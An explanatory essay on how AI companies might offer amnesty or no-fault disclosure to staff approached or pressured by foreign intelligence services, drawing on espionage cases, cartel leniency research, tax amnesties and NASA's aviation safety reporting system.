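# Amnesty and no-fault disclosure for employees approached or pressured by foreign states

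## Foreign approaches to AI staff and why people hide them

Amnesty and no-fault disclosure are promises an employer can make to staff whom a foreign state tries to recruit or coerce. Under no-fault disclosure, the company will not hold it against employees that they reported a contact or that a foreign service targeted them. Under an amnesty, the company also agrees not to punish conduct that broke its rules, if the employee discloses it on stated terms. Both are meant to help the company learn about foreign intelligence work from the people who see it first, who often have reasons to keep quiet. Companies that build advanced AI have had to address this problem quickly because their engineers have knowledge and system permissions that several governments want.

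In 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at an Equinox gym in New York. She told him that her home town was a little place in California not far from his own, and afterwards proposed that they have lunch close to his hotel. He sensed that something was wrong and reported her to Google's security team, who told him she was most likely a spy. He gave his account anonymously to The New York Times and a second person confirmed it, according to Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news-agency summary of the Times article of 2 December. A member of the security team estimated that suspected honey traps (approaches through romance or sex) had nearly doubled in a year. That is one person's estimate, and staff who have heard more warnings will also notice more approaches.

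Nothing in the engineer's account suggests that he gave the woman anything or took anything from her, so his was about the easiest report an employee could make.

### Four kinds of disclosure

An approach is a contact, by or for a foreign state, that seeks information, access or a relationship leading to either. Foreign pressure means threats or inducements that a foreign state directs at an employee or people close to them. A self-report is an employee's own account of an approach, contact, threat or past act, given to someone with authority to receive it.

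The engineer rejected the approach at the gym and broke no rules, so the company had nothing to forgive. A no-fault rule fully covers this case.

An earlier contact or affiliation is harder to judge. An employee may have advised a foreign start-up or held a post at a foreign institute, before or during the job, and never mentioned it. Prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, hid two Chinese affiliations from the company, including his role as founder and chief executive of a start-up that hoped to train large AI models (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Most undisclosed affiliations are presumably nothing like his. But when an employee discloses one, the company cannot easily tell whether it is still active, and the only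 apparent breach may be the failure to disclose it earlier.

Threats raise a different problem, since the employee may be blameless and still be a continuing risk. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock-market listing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. An engineer whose parents live within reach of the state making the threat is still exposed to pressure after reporting it. The company may reasonably want to change the engineer's access, which the engineer may reasonably see as a punishment.

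An employee may also partially comply, giving the foreign state some of what it asked for before reporting the contact. Amnesties exist for this case, and the employee may never have intended to betray their employer. People who take on bogus consultancy work have often already shared information by the time they realise whom they are dealing with, according to a case study in NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, a notice from New Zealand's security service. A company can waive its own discipline for such a person, but it cannot waive the criminal law.

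A single promise of protection will fail in some cases. If the company writes it for employees who walked away from an approach, an engineer who has already sent off two paid reports will correctly conclude that it doesn't cover them, and that engineer knows far more about the operation than someone who walked away. If the wording is broad enough to include the engineer, it also protects someone who sold a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and expects to be caught. The promise is even harder to draft because access, meaning permission to use sensitive systems, models, code or premises, is separate from employment. A company might honestly be able to promise that a threatened employee will keep their job, but not that they will keep their access.

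### How an approach develops

Few approaches begin with a request for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that they may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). The warning signs he lists are a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets.

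Foreign intelligence officers often pose as venture investors, large customers, headhunters or industry advisers, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект спростив шпигунство за керівниками технологічних компаній* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article. An appearance of friendship and business trust can work better than seduction because it less often puts the target on guard. Generative AI has also made it easier to compile a dossier, build a convincing profile, invent a cover story and fake voice messages. The law firm Steptoe's *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage* describes a video in which Roman Rozhavsky, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, says that virtual recruitment has largely replaced the methods of spy films.

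The sequence of an approach is clearest when the method is paid reports. In June 2026 the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a bulletin called *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. It describes Chinese military intelligence officers who pose as recruiters or consultants. Their main targets are people with government or military knowledge, but the steps would need little change to work on AI engineers. The officers advertise for analysts and then press those they hire for "non-public" information, according to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026). The first assignment is an article on a harmless topic. Later ones call for "more privileged information", a phrase that The Nightly's *ASIO warning that Chinese spies using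 LinkedIn and job ads* quotes from the bulletin, and the officers suggest moving to an encrypted messaging app. They pay from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report, and offer more for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

Journalists at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received what looks like the first step in a recruitment attempt. A "William Harrison", writing on behalf of a firm that said it was in Singapore, offered $300 plus bonuses for an analytical article but did not name a topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*.

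Foreign approaches to engineers sometimes begin with an invitation to give a conference talk. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used this method when he tried to recruit an engineer from GE Aviation, the aircraft-engine maker. *Countering Insider Threats and the “Little Hook”*, by the security firm TorchStone Global, describes the usual terms as travel expenses and a small stipend, and calls such a first transaction a "little hook". AI researchers get genuine invitations of this kind all the time, so a false one is hard to pick out.

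Warnings help less than one might hope. Uriel Epshtein, who runs the Renew Democracy Initiative, a group that supports Ukraine, attended a security briefing on romantic approaches as a 21-year-old State Department intern and treated it as an amusing anecdote. In 2023 he met a woman at a European conference who loved his travel stories and wanted to know all about his work and his chairman, Garry Kasparov. Epshtein (2026) recalls in *How To Avoid Honeypots* that he noticed oddities but at first explained them away. His subtitle calls her "a very friendly Russian agent". A promise of no punishment does not help people at that stage, because they do not yet think there is anything to report.

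Early reports help the company most. An employee who has not yet handed anything over has lost nothing and has no motive to distort the story. The false recruiter's name, profile and messages are still live, so the security team can warn colleagues the same person may be approaching, and it can choose whether to cut off the contact or watch it. If the report comes six months later, after information has been handed over, the company must work out what it lost from the account of a frightened witness. But many early reports will concern harmless strangers, and somebody has to sort them. Cleared US defence contractors and universities alone file more than 22,000 suspicious-contact reports a year.

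### How concealment becomes leverage

Suppose an engineer writes a harmless article on public AI policy for a consultancy, earns $300, and says nothing about it at work. The foreign intelligence officer behind the consultancy now has a record of the payment and knows that the engineer kept it quiet. The officer can use the record to pressure the engineer mainly because the employer doesn't know about the payment.

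Intelligence services collect such records on purpose. TorchStone Global writes that in many cases, perhaps most, officers film the early transactions so they can blackmail the target if he refuses the formal pitch. The firm advises clients on this danger, so its "most" deserves some caution, but the practice is old. According to the writer Viktor Suvorov, as cited on Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, Soviet military intelligence, the GRU, recruited owners of small firms at trade shows. A businessman who hid the cash from his own government forgot that the GRU had recorded the payment and could use it against him later. In a more recent Russian case, the insider-risk adviser Christopher Burgess describes gifts that grew in value as the requests grew more sensitive. The target signed receipts, which showed Moscow that he had compromised himself. Signed receipts show this even when the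 target doesn't know that the friend is an intelligence officer.

Each further exchange gives the employee more to explain, including a longer silence. An engineer who could have mentioned an odd email in March has to account in September for four payments and six months of saying nothing. The officer's threat to tell the employer is only as strong as the punishment the engineer expects. The central argument for a no-fault rule is that an engineer who believes the company will take the news calmly has much less to fear from exposure, so the officer has less leverage. An employer's leniency does little about other threats, however. An officer may also threaten to tell a spouse, and according to ICIJ, the Five Eyes services warn that recruiters coax targets into revealing compromising personal information.

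### What the companies have done

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google issued advice to staff during 2026. Prokerala reports that the advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars, and that some companies discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security briefings draw on Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats, in which women arrived at hotel rooms with champagne.

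Counterintelligence hiring has also grown. By mid-November Anthropic had hired 33 people for such work in 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI went from nine to 22 in a year, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. These figures come from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs and were reported by Reuters. Ma puts most of the salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. Some of the new staff monitor their own company's employees. At Anthropic, former US intelligence staff do this in "internal risk" jobs, Constantin writes, citing the Financial Times. Since 2018 Google has used an AI system, Facade, to look for suspicious behaviour in employee activity and document access logs. An employee who is thinking of reporting an approach may well suspect that the report will go to the people who monitor staff.

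In the case that drew most attention, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on or about 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. He is charged with using, or endeavouring to use, a device to intercept oral communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

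Prosecutors have not charged the Saudi former OpenAI engineer with acting for a foreign government. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that they opposed his release, pointing out that he was often in touch with a Saudi royal whom they did not name, and that a judge ordered him held as a flight risk. In November a judge granted bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors moved to revoke his release on 25 November, citing his extensive communications with Saudi officials, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), and the court set a hearing for 3 December. His lawyer says prosecutors have acknowledged finding no new evidence of trade-secret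 theft or of work as an unregistered foreign agent. Investigators are still examining, among other things, the purpose of hundreds of audio files on his computer. No one has established that a state recruited him, so the case cannot show whether a better reporting rule would have made a difference, though it has probably changed how foreign staff expect others to see them.

### What a reporter fears

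The Canadian service advises people who may be targets to report to their organisation's corporate security office, which for an AI engineer means reporting to their employer. People who kept quiet seldom give interviews, so their fears must largely be inferred from their situation.

The most obvious reason to hide an approach is fear of dismissal. Under at-will employment, the US default, an employer may dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, and doubt about whether an employee can still be trusted may well be a lawful reason. If the employee's visa depends on the job, dismissal also threatens their right to stay in the country. Losing access to restricted models can be nearly as bad for a researcher whose work depends on them.

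Suspicion based on nationality is harder to establish, but it exists. Two days after the Justice Department announced the OpenAI arrest, the conservative site Hot Air ran a column titled *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026). The title shows how quickly one arrest can raise doubts about a whole workforce. A Saudi or Chinese engineer with a strange LinkedIn message to report has to guess whether the security team will treat them as a loyal colleague or as someone to investigate. Engineers with relatives in government service or old contacts at a ministry have more reason to worry.

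Fear of prosecution mainly affects people who have already handed something over, and the company cannot rule prosecution out. Since June 2026, a presidential memorandum has directed US agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, including help with vetting personnel, so an employee could reasonably wonder who outside the company will see a report. The employer has even less control over reprisal by the foreign state. An engineer with family in that country may decide that silence is safer for them, and severance terms or assurances about access will not change that decision. Of all these fears, a company can directly address only dismissal, loss of access and the treatment of colleagues by nationality in its promise, though it has some influence over visas.

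Prokerala and The Korea Daily describe warnings, training and controls, but neither identifies a leading AI company that has published a promise not to retaliate against staff who report an approach. Such a promise may still exist, since a news story about spies is unlikely to quote a personnel policy and a company may keep the rule in an internal handbook. The closest thing in the coverage is InternetUA's advice that firms create an atmosphere in which any employee can freely report a strange contact, but a company could follow that advice without promising anything about the jobs of employees who report.

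## What to offer for an early report

An employee deciding whether to report an approach has to guess what the company will do with the report and how likely the company is to find out anyway. Economists have studied the same choice among polluters, tax evaders and price-fixing firms. Their work gives a rough idea of how generous a promise of amnesty must be and how much its effect depends on whether the employee believes it.

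### When reporting beats silence

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets out the basic model. If inspectors catch one waste spill in ten and the fine is $100,000, a factory owner who doesn't report a spill will pay $10,000 on average. If the inspectors offer a fixed fine of $9,900 to any owner who reports, owners who care only about money will accept. The offer hardly encourages spills, because anyone thinking of dumping waste still expects to pay nearly $10,000. In general, an offender who faces a chance of detection p and a sanction s will report when the sanction for reporting is less than p × s, and setting it just below that level leaves deterrence almost unchanged.

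The inspectors don't have to search for the owners who report. Those owners accept a certain sanction in place of an uncertain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. But the inspectors must keep looking for everyone else, because owners report only if they might otherwise be caught.

An employee who has been approached usually takes a risk whether or not they report it, because the company may react badly to a report and may find out if they stay silent. In an example with invented figures, an engineer has written two paid articles for a fake consultancy. Losing the job would cost the engineer $1.5 million in pay, shares and prospects. If the engineer stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the company finds out, and the engineer would then lose the job and a further $1 million in legal fees and career damage.

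Silence then costs 10% of $2.5 million, or $250,000 on average. Reporting costs $1.5 million multiplied by the chance that the company dismisses the engineer anyway, so the two are equal when that chance is about 17%. More generally, reporting has the lower expected cost when q < p(L + F)/L, where q is the chance of dismissal after a report, p is the chance that an employee who stays silent is caught, L is the cost of losing the job and F is the further cost of being caught.

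| Chance of detection | Average cost of silence | Reporting pays if the chance of dismissal is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $125,000 | 8% |
| 10% | $250,000 | 17% |
| 20% | $500,000 | 33% |
| 33% | $825,000 | 55% |
| 60% | $1,500,000 | 100% |

Nobody knows how often hidden foreign contacts are detected. For cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices or share out customers, most published estimates of the detection rate lie between 10% and 33%, according to Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*. Harsher punishment for concealment helps less than better detection. Doubling the further cost to $2 million raises the 17% to only 23%, while doubling the chance of detection raises it to 33%. But companies usually improve detection by watching staff more closely, which may make staff more afraid to report.

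The company's promise works by lowering the engineer's estimate of the chance of dismissal. Suppose the engineer expects a 60% chance of being dismissed for reporting if the company breaks its promise, and no chance if it keeps it. Reporting is then in the engineer's interest only if they are at least 72% sure that the company will keep its word. If the chance of detection is 5%, they must be at least 86% sure.

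Fear of the foreign state can outweigh all of this. Suppose the engineer has parents in that country, would count harm to them as a loss of $5 million, and believes that reporting makes such harm 3 percentage points more likely. The dollar value is crude, but it shows the scale. The expected cost of reporting rises by $150,000, and the highest chance of dismissal the engineer would accept falls from 17% to under 7%. At 5 percentage points the added cost is $250,000, and reporting is no longer worthwhile even if the engineer trusts the company completely. The company could still help by keeping the report secret from the foreign state or, if it has the means, by protecting the parents.

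Employees who have done nothing wrong have little selfish reason to report. If the company later learned that an engineer had ignored one odd lunch invitation, it would probably not dismiss the engineer. If the chance of detection is 10% and the chance of dismissal after detection is also 10%, staying silent has an expected cost of only $15,000. A 1% risk of losing the job for reporting is enough to cancel the financial incentive to report. People in this position report out of loyalty or unease, as the Google engineer at the gym seems to have done, and a no-fault rule has to bring the risk of reporting very close to zero.

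### What antitrust leniency adds

Leniency programmes are published offers of reduced or no penalty to wrongdoers who come forward. The best-studied are those for cartels. The US Justice Department started one in 1978 and substantially revised it for companies in 1993 (Hammond and Barnett, 2008, *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program*). The revision made immunity automatic for the first company in a cartel to report, provided that it met the conditions and no investigation had begun. Members of the same cartel that reported later could not get immunity.

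The programme received 17 applications before 1993, about one a year, and one or two a month afterwards, according to Harrington's *Leniency Programs*. The change to automatic immunity is an obvious explanation, but new federal sentencing guidelines in 1991 had also raised the fines that companies risked by staying silent.

More leniency applications do not prove that there are fewer cartels. In Massimo Motta and Michele Polo's 2003 model, the authority first commits to a full fine, a reduced fine and a level of investigation. Firms then decide in each period whether to collude and whether to cooperate with the authority. Leniency makes convictions easier to obtain, which helps an authority with few investigators. But it also lowers the fine a firm expects when it joins a cartel, so it can encourage collusion. Which effect is larger depends on the fines and the authority's resources.

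*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) used 20 years of US cases to test whether leniency helps detect and deter cartels. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so Miller studied changes in the number discovered. He reasoned that if leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it is introduced, and that if it also deters cartels, discoveries should later fall because there are fewer to find. The 207 cartels he studied fit that pattern, according to *Cartel destabilization effect of leniency programs* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2022). A similar study of 61 European cases, by Steffen Brenner, found no clear deterrent effect.

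Borrell and colleagues compared the European Union, which introduced leniency in 1996, with Spain, which did so in 2008. The cartels that the authorities uncovered had lasted about twice as long in the short run and about half as long in the long run. Theory predicts the short-run increase, because leniency breaks up the weakest cartels at once and leaves the more durable ones to be discovered. Borrell and colleagues could not tell whether leniency makes the most stable cartels, which nobody has discovered, even more stable.

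Researchers can see every cartel in a laboratory experiment. For *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008) had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play a game in pairs, as competing firms. Two players who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel. In three of the four main versions of the game, an undetected cartel had a 10% chance of being discovered each round, which would bring a fine of 200 points per player. The versions differed in how they treated someone who reported the cartel.

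| Rule | New cartels, as a share of chances to form one | Share of periods with a cartel | Reports, as a share of periods with a cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartels legal | 72% | 96% | Not possible |
| Reporter pays the full fine | 32% | 58% | 9% |
| Sole reporter pays nothing | 18% | 26% | 51% |
| Sole reporter receives the partner's fine | 22% | 23% | 94% |

Leniency more than halved the time players spent in cartels compared with fines alone. It did not bring average prices below those in the version of the game where cartels were legal, because the cartels that survived were more stable. The players were also mostly strangers playing for about €25, far less than the value of an engineer's career.

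Much of the effect depended on having a partner to betray. Under leniency, 70% of players who undercut the agreed price also secretly reported the cartel in the same round. The report protected them from the fine while they took their partner's customers. When reporters had to pay the full fine, only 0.2% of players who broke the agreement reported it. After such a report, the two players almost never formed a cartel again, presumably because they no longer trusted each other.

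A lone employee has no accomplice who might confess first, and the foreign intelligence officer will not report the contact to the company. Of the incentives that apply to cartel members, the employee is left only with comparing what they would lose by reporting with what they would lose by staying silent. The distrust that keeps cartels from forming again does not apply either.

A weak form of the race can arise when an officer approaches several colleagues. If two engineers write for the same consultancy and each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will report, each faces a 37% risk of detection, compared with 10% for a lone engineer. In the example above, reporting would then be the better choice if the chance of dismissal were below about 62%. A company can strengthen this effect by telling staff, without naming anyone, that a colleague has reported a particular false recruiter.

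An officer's threat to tell the employer makes it dangerous to refuse quietly, but the employee can still comply and hope to stay hidden. The company's promise has to make reporting look better than complying, which may seem safe for months.

In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Zhou and Gartner studied European decisions from a 16-year period and found that even cartel members often apply for leniency long after their cartel has collapsed. If an employee reports a foreign state's approach that late, the report has lost most of its value to the company.

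### When the government withdrew its promise

In January 2003 the tanker company Stolt-Nielsen signed a leniency agreement with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Since 1998 it had been dividing up customers with two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers. The Division promised not to prosecute the company, or staff who cooperated truthfully, for anything they had done in the conspiracy before 15 January 2003. The company stated that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to end its part once it discovered the conduct.

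Richard Wingfield, the executive who had run the scheme since 2001, found the list that showed how the companies had divided their customers. With this and other evidence from Stolt-Nielsen, the Division obtained guilty pleas from both rivals, $62 million in corporate fines and prison terms for three executives. Judge Kauffman, who later heard the case, wrote in *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (2007) that the Division could not have convicted any company in the industry without this evidence.

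In April 2003 the Division suspended the agreement. It said the company had gone on conspiring after March 2002, when it had supposedly stopped. Wingfield was arrested in June, and in March 2004 the Division formally revoked the company's leniency without having given the company or its executives a chance to answer the allegations.

In *Stolt-Nielsen S.A. v. United States* (Savage, 2005), another judge barred the Division from revoking the agreement. An appeals court overturned that ruling because courts may not stop prosecutors from bringing an indictment. Stolt-Nielsen could use the promise as a defence only after the government charged it. Prosecutors indicted the company, its former chairman and Wingfield in September 2006, and Kauffman dismissed the charges in November 2007.

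Kauffman found that the Division had not proved any breach. The agreement did not mention March 2002 and did not define "discovery" or "prompt and effective action". Because the Division had written the agreement, he read its ambiguities in the defendants' favour. The US Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Will Not Appeal Stolt-Nielsen Decision* (2007) that it would not appeal, and said that Stolt-Nielsen was the only company it had ever tried to remove from the programme.

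The promise held in the end, but Wingfield waited more than four years after his arrest to find out. After the department lost on the facts, the Division changed its standard terms in a way that made the department's discretion harder to challenge. New applicants had to agree not to ask a court to review a revocation before indictment, according to *DOJ Antitrust Divisions Revised Leniency Program Further Restricts Corporate Options*, a note to law firm clients by Behre, Barcella and colleagues (2009).

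If Harrington's application rate is right, the Division tried to withdraw leniency from well under 1% of applicants. Lawyers could know this because they handled many cases and the one dispute took place in open court. Engineers have no similar record to consult, because a company keeps reports of approaches confidential. They may hear about one reporter who left suddenly without learning that 50 others kept their jobs. Engineers also start with weaker rights. Kauffman relied on constitutional limits on prosecutors, which do not bind a private employer, so the company would have to create comparable limits by contract.

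A company that wants employees to report "promptly" should say how many days that means and which event starts the count. It should also say who decides whether an employee has broken the terms of the offer, and let the employee respond before that decision.

### The company's own reasons to disclose

A company that receives a report may itself have to decide whether to disclose it to the government. If an engineer sent controlled technical data to a foreign consultancy, the company may have committed an export-control offence. Under a policy published by the Justice Department's National Security Division in March 2024, a company can generally expect a non-prosecution agreement and no fine if it voluntarily discloses a possible criminal breach of export-control or sanctions law, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. It must still give up any profit from the offence. If there are aggravating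 facts, such as the involvement of senior managers or exports of especially sensitive items, the company may no longer be able to expect this outcome.

The incentive in the civil sanctions rules is more mechanical, since the Treasury's sanctions office generally halves the base penalty when a company voluntarily discloses a violation. Neither offer covers the employee, and to earn full credit for cooperation, a company must normally hand over what it knows about the individuals involved.

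In April 2025 the Justice Department declined to prosecute Universities Space Research Association, a NASA contractor, which had disclosed that an employee had sold controlled aviation software to a Chinese university. The employee went to prison. He had not reported an approach early, and his conduct was far more serious than writing a paid article on public policy. But an engineer who knows of the case will see that an employer can gain leniency for itself by giving evidence against its staff.

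A company therefore should not describe its own expected treatment by prosecutors as if it protected employees. The company must also act fast, because it gets credit for disclosure only if it comes forward before the government is about to find out. The US Department of Justice has revised its corporate policies since 2024, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (2008) marks a 2017 update of the antitrust guidance as rescinded. Because government terms can change, an employee needs a promise that the rules in force on the day of the report will govern the case.

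### Deadlines and repeated amnesties

A generous offer that stays open until the company starts asking questions gives employees a reason to wait. Suppose that in half of the cases where the engineer with a 10% risk of detection would be caught, the engineer would notice the investigation coming and could still report on the original terms. The expected harm from staying silent then falls to little more than half of what it was, and reporting at once is the better choice only if the chance of dismissal after reporting is below about 9%, down from 17%. Full protection should therefore end once the company is investigating the contact, even if the employee does not know about the investigation.

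Repeated tax amnesties give people a reason to wait for the next one. In a typical amnesty, a government gives people a few months to pay old taxes with little or no penalty. American states have held more than a hundred since the early 1980s, and some have repeated them several times. In a laboratory experiment published in 1990, James Alm, Michael McKee and William Beck found that compliance tended to fall after an amnesty, though stronger enforcement afterwards could counter this.

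Tax amnesties are only loosely comparable, since people who hide a tax debt don't have an intelligence officer threatening them. Still, if a company announced a new amnesty after every spy scandal, staff would learn to wait for the next one. A permanent rule, with a reporting deadline that runs from when the employee recognises the approach, avoids this. If the company also wants to clear up old cases when the rule begins, it can offer one time-limited amnesty for them and say that it won't offer another.

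A hard deadline discourages late reports. An engineer who misses it by a week and expects certain dismissal will stay silent unless the chance of detection is at least 60%. The officer then keeps the leverage. A better rule is to reduce protection in steps as the delay grows. In the example, a late reporter who keeps the job but loses $100,000 in bonus is still better off than one who stays silent, as long as the company imposes no further penalty.

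### Certainty, discretion and rewards

The same figures show why a fixed penalty can bring in more reports than a vague promise of mercy. With a fixed penalty, the engineer is certain to lose $100,000 by reporting, but would lose $250,000 on average by staying silent. If the company says only that it "will take self-reporting into account", the engineer may fear a 20% chance of dismissal, which makes the average loss from reporting $300,000. Most people also dislike large risks, so the fixed penalty's real advantage is probably larger.

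Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion. They cannot foresee every case, and a foreign service can use a precise list of what they forgive to judge exactly how far to push a recruit. They can deal with much of this by promising a fixed result for common, minor cases, such as an unsolicited message, a suspicious invitation or a payment for an article based on public information. They cannot make that promise for grave cases, such as a transfer of model weights, but they can say openly that they will use discretion. Engineers whose cases fall in between need advice before they report anything, ideally from someone with no duty to pass on what they say.

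Rewards are harder to justify. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* discusses proposals to pay the first cartel member or manager who brings hard evidence of an undetected cartel. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, rewards brought average prices down to competitive levels. But players also tried to start cartels more often (48%, against 38% under leniency alone), mainly to report their partner and collect the reward.

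A cash reward could lead an engineer to answer a recruiter they would otherwise have ignored. Cash also does little to make up for a lack of trust. In the worked example, a $10,000 reward raises the chance of dismissal that an employee would tolerate by less than one percentage point, and raising it from 17% to 33% would take $250,000. A small thank-you payment would do little harm if it stayed the same however serious the contact was. A larger payment could encourage people to prolong an approach they should have ended on the first day.

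### Does amnesty weaken deterrence?

The main objection to amnesty is that an employee who expects forgiveness has less reason to refuse the foreign state's money. The example of the engineer partly supports this objection. Without an amnesty, taking the money costs the engineer $250,000 on average. With an amnesty that leaves a 5% chance of dismissal, taking the money and then reporting costs $75,000 on average, so accepting a $200,000 offer becomes profitable.

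The antitrust evidence cannot settle this, because leniency deterred cartels partly through the conspirators' fear of one another.

Two conditions prevent much of the abuse of an amnesty. Employees must hand over everything they received, so they can't profit by taking money and then reporting it. The amnesty must also end once an investigation has begun, so they can't hide the money and claim amnesty only when they are under investigation. Someone could still report one payment and conceal others, so the company has to verify each account and withdraw protection from anyone who deliberately lies.

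The usual payments are also small. Nobody who weighed a few thousand dollars from a fake consultancy against a 10% chance of losing $2.5 million would accept the money, with or without an amnesty. Those who do accept often don't yet realise whom they are dealing with, so the threat of dismissal does little to deter them and mainly affects what they do after they find out.

Kaplow and Shavell's solution, a penalty for reporters close to the expected penalty for staying silent, would preserve deterrence almost completely. It fits a spill that has already happened better than a relationship that is still going on. When an engineer reports a first $300 payment, the company can prevent every later transfer, so it can reasonably charge much less than $250,000 for the breach, or nothing. A researcher who has already sold a model's weights can offer far less in return for leniency. Criminal law in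 some countries similarly gives leniency to recruited agents who come forward in time to prevent harm.

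## Who should receive reports and what they may be used for

An engineer has less reason to fear dismissal if the person who receives the report cannot dismiss anyone and is not allowed to pass the report to someone who can. American aviation has the longest experience with this problem, because its regulator first tried to collect pilots' reports itself.

### Why pilots would not report to the regulator

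On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic clearance and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

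The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules for pilots and punishes those who break them, responded with a reporting programme for incidents after 30 April 1975. If anyone involved in a violation reported it in writing within five days, the agency would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of recklessness, crime, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an accident. The agency admitted in the circular announcing the programme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), that fear of enforcement kept many incidents hidden. But pilots had to send their reports to the FAA itself, which offered to keep names secret on written request, as far as the law allowed.

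Six months later the programme had received no reports, Linda Connell recalled in *Safety through confidentiality*, an interview published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Connell later ran the programme's successor. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the information. A pilot who used the scheme had to give the FAA a signed account of a violation, and the FAA could suspend the pilot's licence and would decide what counted as gross negligence.

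Connell was speaking more than 40 years later, and some pilots may have waited because the FAA had already agreed by August 1975 to hand the work to NASA. But while the FAA, which enforces the rules, was collecting the reports, a waiver that covered even the reporter's colleagues attracted nobody. NASA opened its Aviation Safety Reporting System on 15 April 1976 and received about 400 reports a month in its early days, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

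### How NASA handles a report

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the incident to NASA, where two analysts read the report within five working days and screen it for crimes and accidents. Under the FAA's current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names attached in both cases.

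NASA keeps everything else. An analyst may phone the pilot to clarify a detail. NASA then returns the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name, which serves as proof of filing, and keeps no copy of it. The analysts delete any other identifying details and destroy the original. If they spot an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They sent 36 of these alerts in February 2026. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

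The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026, and the total since 1976 exceeds 2.3 million. Most reports no longer come directly from the person who wrote them, but pass through the employer first. In its *Supporting Statement*, a filing to the White House budget office, NASA expected about 126,000 reports in 2025, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (about 85%) from their own reporting programmes. Pilots will evidently report to an employer under the right conditions.

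### Two separate promises

People in aviation often speak of "immunity", but the FAA makes two promises that work differently.

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using a report to NASA, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The ban sets no deadline for reporting and applies even if the pilot broke the rule on purpose.

The other is a waiver of penalty, for cases where the FAA learns of the violation some other way, perhaps from a controller. The agency may still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot meets all of these conditions:

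- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who deliberately broke a rule can therefore report it to NASA without giving the FAA any evidence, but will get no waiver if a controller has already reported the same flight. Even pilots who meant no harm can lose the waiver. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by the law firm Shackelford, describes a case in which the safety board accepted that a pilot had not acted deliberately but still held that the conduct was not inadvertent.

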